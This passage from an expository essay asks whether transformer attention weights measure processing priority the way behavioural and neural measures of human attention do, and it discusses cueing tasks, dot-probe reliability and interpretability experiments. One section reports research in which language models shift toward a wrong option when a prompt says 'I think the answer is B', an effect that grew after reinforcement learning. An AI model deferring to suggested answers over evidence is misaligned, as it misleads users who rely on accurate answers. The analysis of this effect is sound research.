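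*IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) takes a more ambitious approach and trains the attention to explain the model. It combines a model's attention into one score per word, with learned coefficients for layers, heads and individual entries of the queries and keys. It trains these scores to do well on standard tests of explanations, including two that remove words. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's answer falls when the top-ranked words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words remain, so lower is better. (Xie and colleagues credit these two tests to DeYoung and colleagues, while Kadem and Zheng credit them to Jacovi and Goldberg.) The table gives results for ELECTRA, a model similar to BERT, on film reviews and on SNLI's pairs of sentences.

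| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, reviews | Comprehensiveness, SNLI | Sufficiency, reviews | Sufficiency, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.115 | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.514 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.148 | 0.175 | 0.147 | 0.566 |
| LIME | 0.139 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.401 |
| Trained attention, softmax | 0.323 | 0.427 | 0.132 | 0.364 |
| Trained attention, sparsemax | 0.273 | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0.220 |

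Trained attention did much better than average attention on most of these measures, and sparsemax did particularly well on sufficiency. But Xie and colleagues trained a separate version for each criterion and then judged it by that same criterion, while the other methods had no such training. The training objective also includes the model's output on the shortened text, so the scores could improve partly because the model becomes more sensitive to losing the highlighted words, rather than because the explanation describes the original model better. This may be acceptable when building a new system, but it doesn't help anyone understand an existing model.

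None of these methods explains why a head puts its weight where it does. Researchers can study that by disabling one head and watching another head's weights instead of the model's output. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sequences in which the next token depends on a hidden context, so an induction head must select among several earlier occurrences of the current token. The researchers identified other heads whose outputs revealed the context. When they zeroed those heads, the induction heads became much worse at attending to the right successor, and the model's predictions got worse too. Disabling random heads had much smaller effects. An induction head's heatmap would show which earlier token it attended to, but not that the selection depended on information from other heads.

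## How is attention measured in people, and what do the measures establish?

Disabling a head can show that a model uses it, but not whether the model gives one word processing priority over another. The idea of processing priority comes from research on people. Psychologists have no equivalent of an attention weight to read, so they infer priority from performance. In some experiments they give a person a reason to favour one place or object, then check whether responses to it improve. In others they show two things at once and infer from the responses which one the person favoured. Both approaches assume that people respond faster or more accurately to whatever has priority, and that nothing else about the task explains the difference. Most arguments about these measures concern the second assumption.

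### Posner's cueing task

The psychologist Michael Posner developed the best-known task in which the researcher sets the priority. Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, describe a version that works like this:

1. A person looks at the centre of a screen, where either an arrow or a plus sign appears.
2. About a second later, a letter appears to the left or right of the centre.
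3. The person presses a key as soon as any letter appears. The key is the same for both sides.
4. After an arrow, the letter appears on the side it points to 80% of the time. After a plus sign, both sides are equally likely.
5. On about a quarter of the trials no letter appears, which discourages people from pressing too early.

The table shows the average reaction times of 12 volunteers.

| Cue | Reaction time |
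|---|---|
| Valid (the arrow pointed to the correct side) | 249 ms |
| Neutral (plus sign) | 266 ms |
| Invalid (the arrow pointed to the wrong side) | 297 ms |

Responses were 17 ms faster after a valid cue than after a neutral one, and 31 ms slower after an invalid cue. *Visual attention*, a review by Woodman (2026), credits Posner's group with the idea of adding the neutral condition. Without it, we couldn't tell how much of the 48 ms difference between valid and invalid cues came from valid cues speeding responses and how much from invalid cues slowing them.

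The neutral condition may not be perfectly neutral, though. Posner and colleagues generally found more premature responses after arrows than after plus signs, so an arrow may make people readier to press the key whatever happens next. That would overstate how much a valid arrow speeds responses and understate how much an invalid one slows them. It wouldn't change the 48 ms difference between valid and invalid trials, because both begin with an arrow.

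Because people pressed the same key for both sides, the arrow could not have helped by preparing a particular hand movement. To check whether any useful hint would speed people up, the researchers included a letter in the cue on some trials, and that letter appeared 80% of the time. Reaction times were 267 ms when this hint was right, 270 ms when it was wrong and 274 ms without a hint, so knowing which letter was likely to appear made almost no difference. This is less surprising given that people had to press the key for any letter.

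The size of the effect depends on how the researcher sets the priority. In another experiment, one of four lights was the likely target for a whole block of trials. People knew which one, but nothing reminded them before each trial. They were still slower when an unlikely light came on, but no faster than usual for the likely one. Posner and colleagues suggest that people don't keep preparing for a place unless something prompts them on each trial.

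### Seeing better or answering more readily

Faster responses don't necessarily mean better perception. The target usually appears where the arrow points, so people might reasonably need less evidence before reporting one there. The psychologist Marilyn Shaw argued that this shift in willingness to respond explains the whole cueing effect.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two possibilities. Suppose a faint dot appears on half of the trials and people say whether they saw it. A hit is a "yes" when the dot was there, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it wasn't. Sensitivity, written d′, is

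$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Here are three invented cases:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncued place | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| Cued place, if people only say "yes" more readily | 84% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Cued place, if people see better | 77% | 23% | 1.5 |

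The hit rate rises most in the middle row, although perception hasn't improved. A researcher who counted only hits would wrongly conclude that perception had improved.

The calculation is harder when the dot could be in several places, because if someone says "yes" when there was no dot, it isn't clear which place the false alarm belongs to. Bashinski and Bacharach reported in 1980 that cues improve sensitivity. Müller and Findlay objected in 1987 that the calculation behind this result favoured the cued place, and with a corrected method they found that cues only made people more willing to say "yes".

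In *Visual Attention Modulates Signal Detectability*, Hawkins, Hillyard and colleagues (1990) suspected that the correction had gone too far. People who wrongly think they saw a dot may tend to place it where the cue pointed, which would raise the false-alarm rate there and make sensitivity look worse. So they asked about one place at a time. A cue marked one of four boxes, a dot might flash in a box for a fraction of a second, and a pattern then covered all four. An arrow then pointed to one box, and people said whether a dot had been in it. The arrow usually pointed to the cued box, but the correct answer was "yes" half of the time for every box, so people gained nothing by saying "yes" more often for the cued one.

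The table gives results for two kinds of cue. Beta measures how much evidence people require before saying "yes", and a higher value means they require more.

| Cue | Measure | Valid | Neutral | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker at the centre pointing to a box | d′ | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| | Beta | 0.92 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Flash at the box itself (longer-lasting dots, near the centre) | d′ | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.33 |
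| | Beta | 0.92 | 2.23 | 3.34 |

With the central marker, sensitivity was twice as high after valid cues as after invalid ones, and beta did not change reliably. This is good evidence against Shaw's view that cueing affects only the decision, though only four people took part in this experiment. The flash changed both sensitivity and beta. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that people sometimes mistook the flash for the dot, which would make them say "yes" too often at the cued box.

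Later experiments support the idea that cues can change both people's sensitivity to a target and their willingness to report one. *Space- and feature-based attention operate both independently and interactively within latent components of perceptual decision making* (2023) reports a sensitivity (d′) of 1.26 after valid cues to a location and 0.81 after invalid ones. In *Action Biases Perceptual Decisions Toward Expected Outcomes*, valid cues increased both. Reaction times alone can't show how much each change contributed.

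The design of the task can also determine which change appears. In a pilot study, Posner and colleagues asked people to press a key for digits and do nothing for letters. People responded very fast at the cued place but often pressed the key for letters by mistake. When people had one key for digits and another for letters, valid cues still made them faster, and error rates were about the same for all cues.

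Even a clear rise in d′ does not show which mechanism produced it. Hawkins and colleagues describe two that would each improve performance. The brain might amplify signals from the cued place, or it might read them out first, before they fade.

### Attending without looking

People can attend to something by looking at it, which psychologists call overt attention, or without moving their eyes, which is covert attention. Cameras can measure overt attention by recording precisely where someone looks. Posner, Cohen and Rafal say in *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting* that researchers can infer covert attention from how efficiently people detect targets at a cued location compared with elsewhere.

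Woodman traces the demonstration to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who looked into a dark box through two pinholes. He kept his gaze fixed while paying attention to one region of the darkness, then lit the box for an instant with a spark. He could make out the objects in that region but not the others.

Eye-movement recordings from the cueing task support the same conclusion. In an earlier study, Posner's group found eye movements of more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials, and these trials did not affect the costs and benefits. In the experiment with four people, Hawkins and colleagues found no systematic eye movement towards the cued box.

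Gaze and attention are closely linked. *No one knows what attention is* (Hommel, Chapman and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which, just before people moved their eyes, they became better at telling shapes apart at the place they were about to look. The same happened at a place they were about to reach for, even when their eyes stayed still. Where someone looks is therefore useful evidence of what has priority, but an eye tracker would have missed the priority given to the place people were about to reach for.

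### The dot-probe task

In the cueing task, the researcher knows which place should have priority. The dot-probe task is meant to show what a person favours without any instruction. Two pictures, one threatening and one neutral, appear side by side and then disappear, and a small target replaces one of them. If people respond faster when the target replaces the threatening picture, their attention was presumably already there. The bias score is the average reaction time for targets that replace neutral pictures minus the average for targets that replace threatening ones. Researchers have used the task in hundreds of studies, many of them about whether anxious people pay more attention to threats.

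Kappenman, Farrens and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral and ERP measures of attentional bias to threat in the dot-probe task*, gave 360 trials to each of 96 students. The average reaction time was 529 ms for targets that replaced threatening pictures and 527 ms for those that replaced neutral ones, so there was no overall bias. The averages could have hidden real differences between students if threats attracted some and repelled others. In that case, a student's bias on the odd-numbered trials should have predicted their bias on the even-numbered trials. The correlation between the two was 0.03, so the bias score measured almost nothing stable about a student.

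Researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.70. *The talking heads attentional bias assessment task* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 0.22 and 0.27 for the dot-probe score. *Emotional information-processing correlates of positive mental health in adolescence* found reliabilities of 0.02 for angry faces, 0.17 for happy faces and −0.07 for faces in pain among 448 adolescents, and left the scores out of its analysis. The largest test is *No Evidence of Reliability Across 36 Variations of the Emotional Dot-Probe Task*, which varied the pictures, their timing and their arrangement. Across 9,600 participants, none of the 36 versions had a reliability above zero, and anxious participants' scores were no more reliable.

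Low reliability limits what a score can predict. The highest correlation one can expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.03, the dot-probe score could correlate at most 0.17 with anxiety, even if the anxiety questionnaire were perfectly reliable.

The reaction times themselves are not the problem. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) Augments the Effects of Gamified, Mobile Attention Bias Modification*, average reaction times had reliabilities of 0.92 to 0.99, but the two bias scores from the first dot-probe session had only 0.11 and 0.39. The trouble comes from subtracting one average from another. If both averages vary equally between people, have reliability r and correlate with each other at c, then

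$$\text{reliability of the difference}=\frac{r-c}{1-c}$$

With r = 0.98 and c = 0.97, the reliability of the difference score is only 0.33. A slow person is slow in both conditions, so the subtraction removes most of the stable differences between people and leaves the noise.

The cueing effect is also a difference between reaction times, but researchers mostly use it to study the average effect rather than to compare individuals. If everyone's cueing effect were between 46 and 50 ms, the effect would be beyond doubt, but the task would be nearly useless for ranking people. *The reliability paradox* examines this conflict in several tasks, including the Posner cueing task. For the same reason, dot-probe scores that are poor measures of individuals could still reveal an average difference between large groups of anxious and calm people. But the dot-probe task, unlike the cueing task, doesn't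 produce a strong average effect, at least among typical participants.

### Attempts to repair the dot-probe task

Kappenman and colleagues also recorded a brain signal called the N2pc, a small voltage difference between the two sides of the head that appears when a person attends to something on one side. It showed a clear shift of attention towards the threatening pictures about 200 ms after they appeared, with a reliability of 0.515. Attention had probably moved away from the pictures by the time the target appeared at 500 ms, so the researchers suggested showing the target earlier. Some of the 36 versions had a delay of only 100 ms and were no more reliable, although 100 ms may be too early to detect the shift.

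Other researchers have kept the task but changed how they score it. Molloy, in *Evaluating Traditional and Newer Indices of Attention Bias Among People With Social Anxiety Disorder*, describes scores based on how much a person's bias varies, and scores that compute bias trial by trial instead of averaging first. But someone whose reaction times vary a lot for any reason, such as tiredness, may get a high variability score each time, so the score could be reliable without measuring attention to threat.

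Eye tracking has given more consistent scores, especially when researchers add up the time people spend looking at each picture over several seconds. This total measures prolonged looking instead of a brief covert shift of attention. Prolonged looking may be more useful to measure in anxious people. *The talking heads attentional bias assessment task* replaces the old procedure with a new one, which it presents as reliable.

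A reliable measure can also be hard to interpret. The N2pc was much more consistent than the reaction-time score, but neither was related to anxiety. Kappenman and colleagues point out that threatening and neutral photographs also differ in brightness and other visual features, so the N2pc may partly reflect those differences rather than the threat.

### Priority maps and brain signals

Many researchers suppose that the brain maintains a priority map, which gives each location in view a level of priority, to explain why people attend to one object rather than another. *Terms of debate* (2024), an attempt to agree on definitions, distinguishes this from a salience map, which registers only how much something stands out from its surroundings. A priority map also reflects the person's goals and what has happened before. *Past and present goals are represented concurrently during visual search*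 (2026) calls this last influence "selection history".

Behavioural experiments can separate these influences. A single yellow object among blue ones is easy to find however many blue ones there are, because it stands out. Goals also matter. Woodman describes an experiment in which people searched for a green target while irrelevant white or green dots appeared nearby. Only the green dots slowed them down. In another experiment, people found targets faster in arrangements they had seen before, even though they couldn't recognise those arrangements.

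*Dissociations between spatial-attentional processes within parietal cortex* describes the priority map as a layout of "attentional weights". Unlike a transformer's attention weights, these are theoretical quantities that researchers have to estimate from behaviour or brain activity.

Recordings from single neurons come closest to showing priority directly. Woodman describes cells in V4, a visual area of the monkey brain, that each respond to a limited region of the scene. One cell fires strongly for a red vertical bar and weakly for a green horizontal one. When both bars are in its region and the monkey attends to neither, the cell fires at roughly the average of the two rates. When the monkey is searching for one of the bars, the cell fires almost as if that bar were alone. The image on the retina is the same in both cases, so the change in firing must come from the monkey's task.

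Brain signals have two advantages over reaction times. They show when a change happens, whereas a key press comes at the end of a long series of steps, and they don't require a response to the object of interest. But they can show that the brain favoured something without showing that this affected what the person did. The threatening pictures in Kappenman and colleagues' study attracted attention, as indicated by the N2pc, but had no measurable effect on reaction times. If processing priority includes greater influence on behaviour, the N2pc alone can't establish that something has priority.

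The N2pc and the reaction-time score had a correlation of −0.08 in that study. Their reliabilities were 0.515 and 0.03, so the correlation could not be expected to exceed about 0.12 even if they measured exactly the same thing. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that they measure different kinds of attention.

Brain signals can also be ambiguous. Cells in the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, seem to track where an animal is attending. Hommel and colleagues note that many of them also respond differently depending on the movement the animal is about to make. Researchers have argued for more than four decades about whether this region directs attention or plans actions. Recording from it while an animal is both attending and planning a movement can't settle the question.

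### Whether attention causes these effects or names them

Posner and colleagues treated attention as a cause. They proposed that the arrow makes a central attentional system line up with the pathways from the expected place, which speeds up detection. In a 2002 review, Diego Fernandez-Duque and Mark Johnson contrasted such theories with ones that treat attention as an effect. *Attention is complex* summarises the alternative: objects compete for processing, and "attention" is a name for the outcome when one of them wins. No separate attention system has to choose the winner in these theories.

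Britt Anderson defends the second view in *There is no such thing as attention* (2011), arguing that psychologists have turned an effect into a thing and then used it as a cause. Explanations can then become circular, as when someone says that people respond faster at the cued place because they attend to it, and cites the faster responses as evidence that they attend to it. In *Stop Paying Attention to Attention* (2021), Anderson wrote that the original arguments still stood.

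Hommel and colleagues add that the word "attention" covers too many abilities. Psychologists use it for searching a scene, ignoring distractions, doing two tasks at once and staying alert for a long time, among others, and these are unlikely to share one mechanism. Some theories treat attention as the bottleneck that limits processing, and others as the brain's way of coping with that bottleneck. Hommel and colleagues propose dropping the term as a label for a particular system and studying the mechanisms that select what to perceive and do.

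In *Orientation Probability and Spatial Exogenous Cuing Improve Perceptual Precision and Response Speed by Different Mechanisms* (2017), Anderson and a colleague compared two ways of helping people judge a tilted pattern: making some tilts more common than others, and briefly cueing the pattern's location. Both made people faster and more precise, but the effects were independent, which suggests that they arise in different ways. Grouping them together as "attention" is therefore correct if the word means a class of effects, but a mistake if it means a single cause.

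One reply is that competition can't fully explain attention. *Attention is complex* discusses a model by Krauzlis and colleagues in which attention results from competition between circuits deep in the brain, so there is no need to imagine a little person in the head who decides where to attend. But Krauzlis and colleagues admit that the model still needs some form of control, since people can follow an instruction to watch the left side of a screen. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* (2020) defends a narrower use of the word "attention", for selection that guides action by favouring some things over others. It concludes that this use covers only about half of the word's current meanings, which concedes a good deal to Hommel and colleagues.

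The researcher varies the arrows from trial to trial and measures the result, so the 48 ms difference is a causal effect of the arrows, and the charge of circularity doesn't apply to it. The charge applies only when someone names attention as the step in between without independent evidence for it. Hommel and colleagues cite experiments that might provide such evidence, in which stimulating cells in areas that control eye movements changed the focus of attention. A defender of the causal view could say that these cells belong to an attention system. Hommel and colleagues would answer that the cells are part of a system for planning movements, and that calling it an attention system explains nothing more.

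## Do attention weights measure processing priority as behavioural measures do?

The volunteers in Posner's cueing task responded 48 ms faster after a valid arrow than after an invalid one. Psychologists infer from this that the cued place had priority, though the reaction times don't show how the arrow affected performance. Someone who reads a heatmap reasons in the opposite direction, inferring an effect on the answer from the attention weights, which are part of the model's processing. The weights show how a head divides its weighted sum, but not whether this affects the answer.

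Attention weights measure routing directly, but priority must still be inferred from them, so being easy to print doesn't make them the better measure. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) explains that psychologists use cues to control where a person's attention goes, and so know where it went. People who study transformers often skip this step, which leaves them with no independent evidence of priority to check the weights against.

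### Neural recordings as a fairer comparison

One could object that this comparison is unfair to attention weights, because they are internal signals and their human counterpart is a recording from the brain. Neuroscientists do treat some of these recordings as signs of attention. Lindsay reports that a cell in the visual system typically fires 20 to 30% faster when a cue directs attention to the part of the scene it responds to. In *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention*, Wang, Herman and Krauzlis (2022) found that in a midbrain area of mice, cues raised activity for the cued place and did not lower it for the other.

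The objection is right that recordings are the closer counterpart, but neuroscientists don't infer attention from a raw recording, so the heatmap alone doesn't show attention either. They keep the image the same, change only the cue, and look for differences in activity. The philosopher Wayne Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, argues that a brain signal counts as a sign of attention only in the context of a task. One of his examples is the N2pc, a voltage difference between the two sides of the head that can appear only if there is something different to attend to on the left and right. In the usual version of the attentional blink task, people watch for two targets in a rapid stream at the centre of the screen. This can't produce an N2pc, but researchers don't conclude that people do the task without attention.

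Neuroscientists have also intervened on the brain areas they record from. Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018), in *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, trained monkeys to detect a change in motion without looking at it. Temporarily inactivating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus could make the monkeys worse at this. *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* found that inactivating the superior colliculus disrupted attention-related firing in the caudate nucleus. Researchers have therefore linked such signals to both cues and performance, and attention weights need both links too.

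### A cueing task for a vision transformer

Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025), in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, tried to establish both links in a small model. They gave a vision transformer a memory and trained it on a version of the cueing task. Each trial consisted of seven images:

1. A blank image came first, then a cue at one of two places. The cue's appearance indicated how likely a later change was to happen there (25, 50, 75 or 100%).
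2. After another blank image, four striped patches appeared.
3. On half of the trials, one patch then changed its tilt. The model earned a reward for reporting a change, or for waiting until the end if there was none.

With the 100% cue, the trained model detected about half of the 10° changes at the cued place but only about 15% of those at an uncued place. With the 25% cue, the difference mostly disappeared. We would expect this if the cue sets priority, because a 25% cue carries no information when there are four patches.

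Almost all of the attention weight went to the cued place when the cue appeared, and stayed there during the blank image. The weight spread out when the patches appeared, then shifted back towards the cued place just before a change was due. This shift was stronger after more reliable cues. A large change somewhere else could pull the weight away, though less easily after a reliable cue.

Morgan and colleagues then set the weights by hand. Moving the weight at the moment of the change altered how often and how quickly the model reported the change, by affecting both its sensitivity and its willingness to respond. Increasing the weight on the cued place earlier, while the cue was showing, had little effect. Morgan and colleagues point out that the effect of stimulating monkeys' brains also depends on timing. But the model's weight on the cued place was already close to 1 while the cue was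 showing, so it could hardly be increased.

In this model, then, the weights are a reasonable index of priority. It helps that the model has only four image patches, one for each stimulus, and a memory that limits what it can carry from one image to the next. Priority also depended on the training method. Two versions trained on correct answers instead of rewards did the task reasonably well but detected changes about equally often whatever the cue. A transformer can therefore compute attention weights and perform a cueing task without giving the cued location priority.

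### Cues in language models

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, come closest to a cueing experiment on language models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B," and measured how much the cue raised the probability of that option. They also identified "reader" heads, which usually put their largest weight on the letter of the cued option, and recorded how often this happened.

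They treat the second measure as only descriptive. The letter "B" also labels one of the options, so a head may put weight on it because the model is already about to answer "B". The weight would then partly result from the choice rather than cause it.

To see whether weights and behaviour change together, they compared versions of the same model before and after its final stage of reinforcement learning. The cue had a larger effect on the later version in 12 of 13 comparisons, and the reader heads generally put more weight on the cued letter. But in the OLMo-2 models, attention to the text of the cue fell. Someone who measured only the weight on the sentence "I think the answer is B" would have concluded that the cue was losing priority, when its influence was growing.

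Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the weights were responsible. They replaced the attention weights in six middle layers of each version of a model with those the other version had computed for the same prompt. For suggested answers, this moved the cue's effect 61 to 73% of the way to the other version's level. In Tulu-3, some randomly chosen sets of layers moved the effect about as far, but these sets included a layer containing another important head. None of the 20 random sets per model that avoided such layers moved the effect as much as 30% of the way.

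This is strong evidence that the distribution of attention weights can control how much a cue matters. It is much weaker evidence that a heatmap shows how much a cue matters, because the heads with the clearest patterns were not the ones that mattered most. Changing the weights of the reader heads alone did not move Tulu-3 towards the other version, and moved OLMo-2 less than halfway. The researchers also identified "writer" heads, which had a large effect on the answer but usually put their largest weight somewhere other than the cued letter. In one test on a Llama model, they replaced the outputs of three reader heads and three writer heads with the outputs those heads had without the misleading context. This reversed about half of the changed answers, and replacing only the writers' outputs reversed almost as many.

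Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma-2-2b's attention to a cue to a tenth of its original level. This removed 75% of the wrong answers that the cue had added, but also 76% of the accuracy it had added when it pointed to the correct option.

Unlike the arrow in Posner's task, which gave no information about which key to press, "I think the answer is B" names a response. The model might process all the options equally well and then defer to the user, just as a person might say "yes" more readily at the cued place without seeing any better there. The study is good evidence about what makes a cue influential, but it doesn't show that the cued option had an advantage in processing.

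*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) avoids part of this problem because its images contain information about the correct answer. It used counting and colour questions in which the image contradicts the answer a model's training favours. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, all four models put less weight on the parts of the image that suggested the favoured answer and more on the parts that showed the correct one. Masking the misleading parts improved accuracy more than masking random parts, so the shift in weights went in a useful direction. However, the size of the improvement from masking, compared with that from examples, varied by task.

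### A closer counterpart of Posner's task

A fairer experiment would use a cue that indicates which item matters without revealing the answer. Suppose a prompt contains a list of 50 people's locker codes, followed by a question about one person's code. A cue before the list indicates either that the question will probably be about Ada or that it could be about anyone. When the cue names Ada, the question is about her 80% of the time. Across prompts, each person is cued and tested equally often.

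The cue has to come before the list, since a later cue couldn't change how the model processes the list. The task also has to be hard enough for the model to make mistakes, as Lindsay says tasks for studying people's attention to sensory inputs generally are. Naming Ada in the cue repeats her name, and induction heads respond to repetition whatever it means, so an extra control should mention Ada but state that she is no more likely than anyone else to be the subject of the question.

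The researcher would record the probability of the correct code and the total attention weight on the tested person's entry, using heads chosen beforehand on other prompts. This table uses invented numbers to show three possible results, with the values for valid, neutral and invalid cues in that order.

| Possible result | Weight on the tested entry | Probability of the correct code |
|---|---|---|
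| Weights and answers both change | 0.30, 0.20, 0.14 | 0.86, 0.80, 0.68 |
| Only the weights change | 0.30, 0.20, 0.14 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Only the answers change | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.86, 0.80, 0.68 |

If only the weights changed, the cue would have altered the routing without giving the entry any advantage in performance. The answers might instead change while the weights stayed the same, in which case the entry would have gained priority in some way that these weights don't show. For example, the vectors at Ada's entry might hold her code more clearly.

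Even if both changed, each might be a separate effect of the cue. To check, the researcher could run the invalid prompts again with the weights from the neutral ones. Suppose the probability of the correct code rose from 0.68 to 0.77. The weights would then account for

$$\frac{0.77-0.68}{0.80-0.68}=0.75$$

of the cost of an invalid cue. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to compare their two versions of a model. A yes-or-no question, such as whether Ada's code is 4172, would also allow the researcher to calculate d′ and separate accuracy from a general readiness to say "yes".

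The cue might well have no effect on either measure. An ordinary transformer can return to any earlier token once it reaches the question, so it gains less by favouring one entry in advance. Morgan and colleagues gave their model a limited memory for this reason. Reaction time also has no simple equivalent, since a model with a fixed number of layers performs the same sequence of steps for every token. For models that reason before answering, the length of the reasoning might serve instead.

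### Five tests for an index of priority

An index of priority should change when someone manipulates priority independently, and it should predict gains and losses in performance. It should also stay the same when irrelevant factors change, give consistent results, and describe the whole system rather than one head at one position. The table shows how the main candidates do on these tests. "Unknown" means there seems to be no suitable experiment yet.

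| Test | Raw weights | Weights combined with vector lengths | Rollout | Gradients or erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with priority | In some models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Predicts gains and costs | In some heads and layers | Unknown | Doubtful | Predicts effects on output, not necessarily priority |
| Ignores irrelevant factors | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Gives consistent results | Depends on the task | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
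| Describes the whole system | No | No | Only its attention weights | Yes |

Erasure measures an entry's effect on the output, which doesn't show whether the model gave that entry priority. Suppose the question asks for Ada's code. Deleting her entry would ruin the answer after a valid, neutral or invalid cue, so erasure would give the entry a very high score every time. The answer depends on the entry whether or not the model gave it priority. Priority would only appear as a difference in performance between the cues. A gradient has a similar limitation, since it measures how sensitive the output is to an entry and not whether the model processed that entry better than the others.

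Softmax guarantees that higher attention weights for some elements leave less for the rest, even in a head with random parameters. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024), a review comparing human attention with transformers, likens this trade-off to how people concentrate on some things and neglect others. The trade-off can look like evidence of impaired performance, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do worse on anything. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* is more informative because it varies the strength of attention in an image classifier to trace how attention helps and harms performance.

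Irrelevant factors affect all of these measures. Attention sinks are the most obvious example for raw weights. Including vector lengths reduces that problem, but rollout ignores those lengths and also favours early tokens. Gradients also depend on how certain the model is, and erasure on how odd the altered text is. Position can mislead in subtler ways. In the phrase "marinated lamb", "marinated" shows which sense of "lamb" is meant, but it is also the preceding word. A head with a large weight from "lamb" to "marinated" might be tracking the meaning, or it might favour the previous word everywhere. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) separates these possibilities by subtracting each head's average weight on the preceding word. It also reports that some heads began to put weight on such clues at about the same point in training as the model became much better at telling the senses apart. That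 timing makes the heads worth testing, but it doesn't show that they caused the improvement.

Repeating a measurement, as psychologists do to test consistency, establishes very little about attention weights, because a model normally computes the same weights each time it reads the same prompt. A better test would vary the wording of the prompt, the order of the list, and the random seed used to train the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison of seeds suggests that the weights would be more consistent on some tasks than on others.

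The index in the locker experiment would also be a difference between two weights, one with a valid cue and one without. Like the dot-probe score, it could be unreliable even if the weights were highly consistent, because position and wording might determine most of the weight in both conditions.

Attention weights don't describe the whole system. A weight of 0.6 in one head can't be ranked against a weight of 0.3 in another, because the first head may have no effect on the answer. Taking vector lengths into account makes contributions within a layer comparable, and rollout combines the weights of all the layers, but both methods leave out much of the model. Only gradients and erasure follow the whole path from input to output, and neither was designed to measure priority.

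### Weights as a measure of selective routing

The most modest defence of attention weights is that they measure selective routing, meaning how much each head draws on each position. This is true by definition for a single head, and the experiments that swapped or reset weights show that routing can affect behaviour. *From Cognition to Computation* makes the slightly stronger claim that this routing is a form of selective attention. Whether that is justified depends on what else attention requires.

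Lindsay defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. She thinks self-attention fits this definition poorly and that the older recurrent translation networks came closer. Their attention changed as each word of the translation required different information, whereas self-attention mostly uses words to shape one another's representations. She suggests that the nearest psychological equivalent of self-attention may be priming, as when people recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital". She also warns that attention weights may not explain a model's behaviour in the expected way.

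Part of this argument fits today's language models less well. Lindsay argued that self-attention has no obvious component driven by the needs of the decoder, the part of a translation model that produces the output. But many current models have no separate encoder and decoder, and an instruction at the start of a prompt can affect the queries of every later token. The task can therefore control how attention routes information between tokens, although this doesn't show that any particular weight reflects the task.

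The lack of a tight capacity limit may matter less than it seems. The philosopher Sebastian Watzl argues in *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom* (The Brains Blog) that attention exists to make behaviour flexible, not to protect a small brain from too much information. He says people with the processing power of all of Google's servers would need priorities even more, because information is useless unless it is organised. On this view, a large language model could need something like attention. The evidence for this would be a change in how the model prioritises information when its goals or circumstances change.

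### Effects on output as the only measure

A stricter position is that only effects on what a model does can measure priority. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) shows how to do this without looking inside the model. In one experiment, a model estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from an image and a written hint, which sometimes disagreed. The relative influence of the two can be described by

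$$\text{answer}=w\times\text{image value}+(1-w)\times\text{text value}$$

Suppose the image puts the marker at 0.50, the text implies 0.60 and the model answers 0.53. Then w, the image's weight, is 0.7, so the image influences the answer more than the text does. The study compared these weights with those of an ideal observer, which relies more on whichever source is more accurate. All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal observer did. When the researchers removed the ruler, five of the models gave the image an average weight of only 0.00 to 0.07, although the ideal observer would have given it 0.02 to 0.20.

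These weights describe the whole model's behaviour, which no single head's weights do. They also change when the quality of the evidence changes. But like a reaction time, they don't reveal the mechanism. The model might have processed the image poorly, or processed it well and then relied on the text.

Wu's theory gives this position some philosophical support. He holds that selecting something to guide a response is enough for attending to it. Different systems might achieve this selection in different ways. Researchers credit bees with attention because bees respond selectively to a location, even though bees lack a neocortex, which most studies of primate attention focus on. By the same reasoning, if a model selects Ada's entry to answer the question, it attends to that entry however its heads distribute their weights. Wu is writing about subjects with minds, so his theory applies to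 a language model only by analogy, unless the model also has a mind.

Wu also gives a reason not to treat weights as amounts of attention. Many theories of vision include a salience map with graded values, but the map feeds a mechanism that selects one place, so graded values don't require graded selection. In the same way, a weight of 0.6 doesn't mean that a word got 60% of the model's attention. Wu suggests measuring the amount of attention by how long, or how often, someone selects a thing to guide a response. For a language model, this might mean counting the steps of an answer at which the model relied on a given passage.

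Critics doubt that selecting something for action is enough for attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* describes Watzl's objection that people can perform habitual actions inattentively even when they have to select a target, as when they switch on a light in a familiar room. Wu replies that attention is present in such cases but automatic, so people don't notice it. If Watzl is right, a word could determine a model's output without having priority in the sense that interests psychologists. For example, a model will very probably produce "time" after "once upon a". All three words may affect this prediction, but it would be odd to say that the model pays close attention to "upon".

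### Whether a single measure can exist

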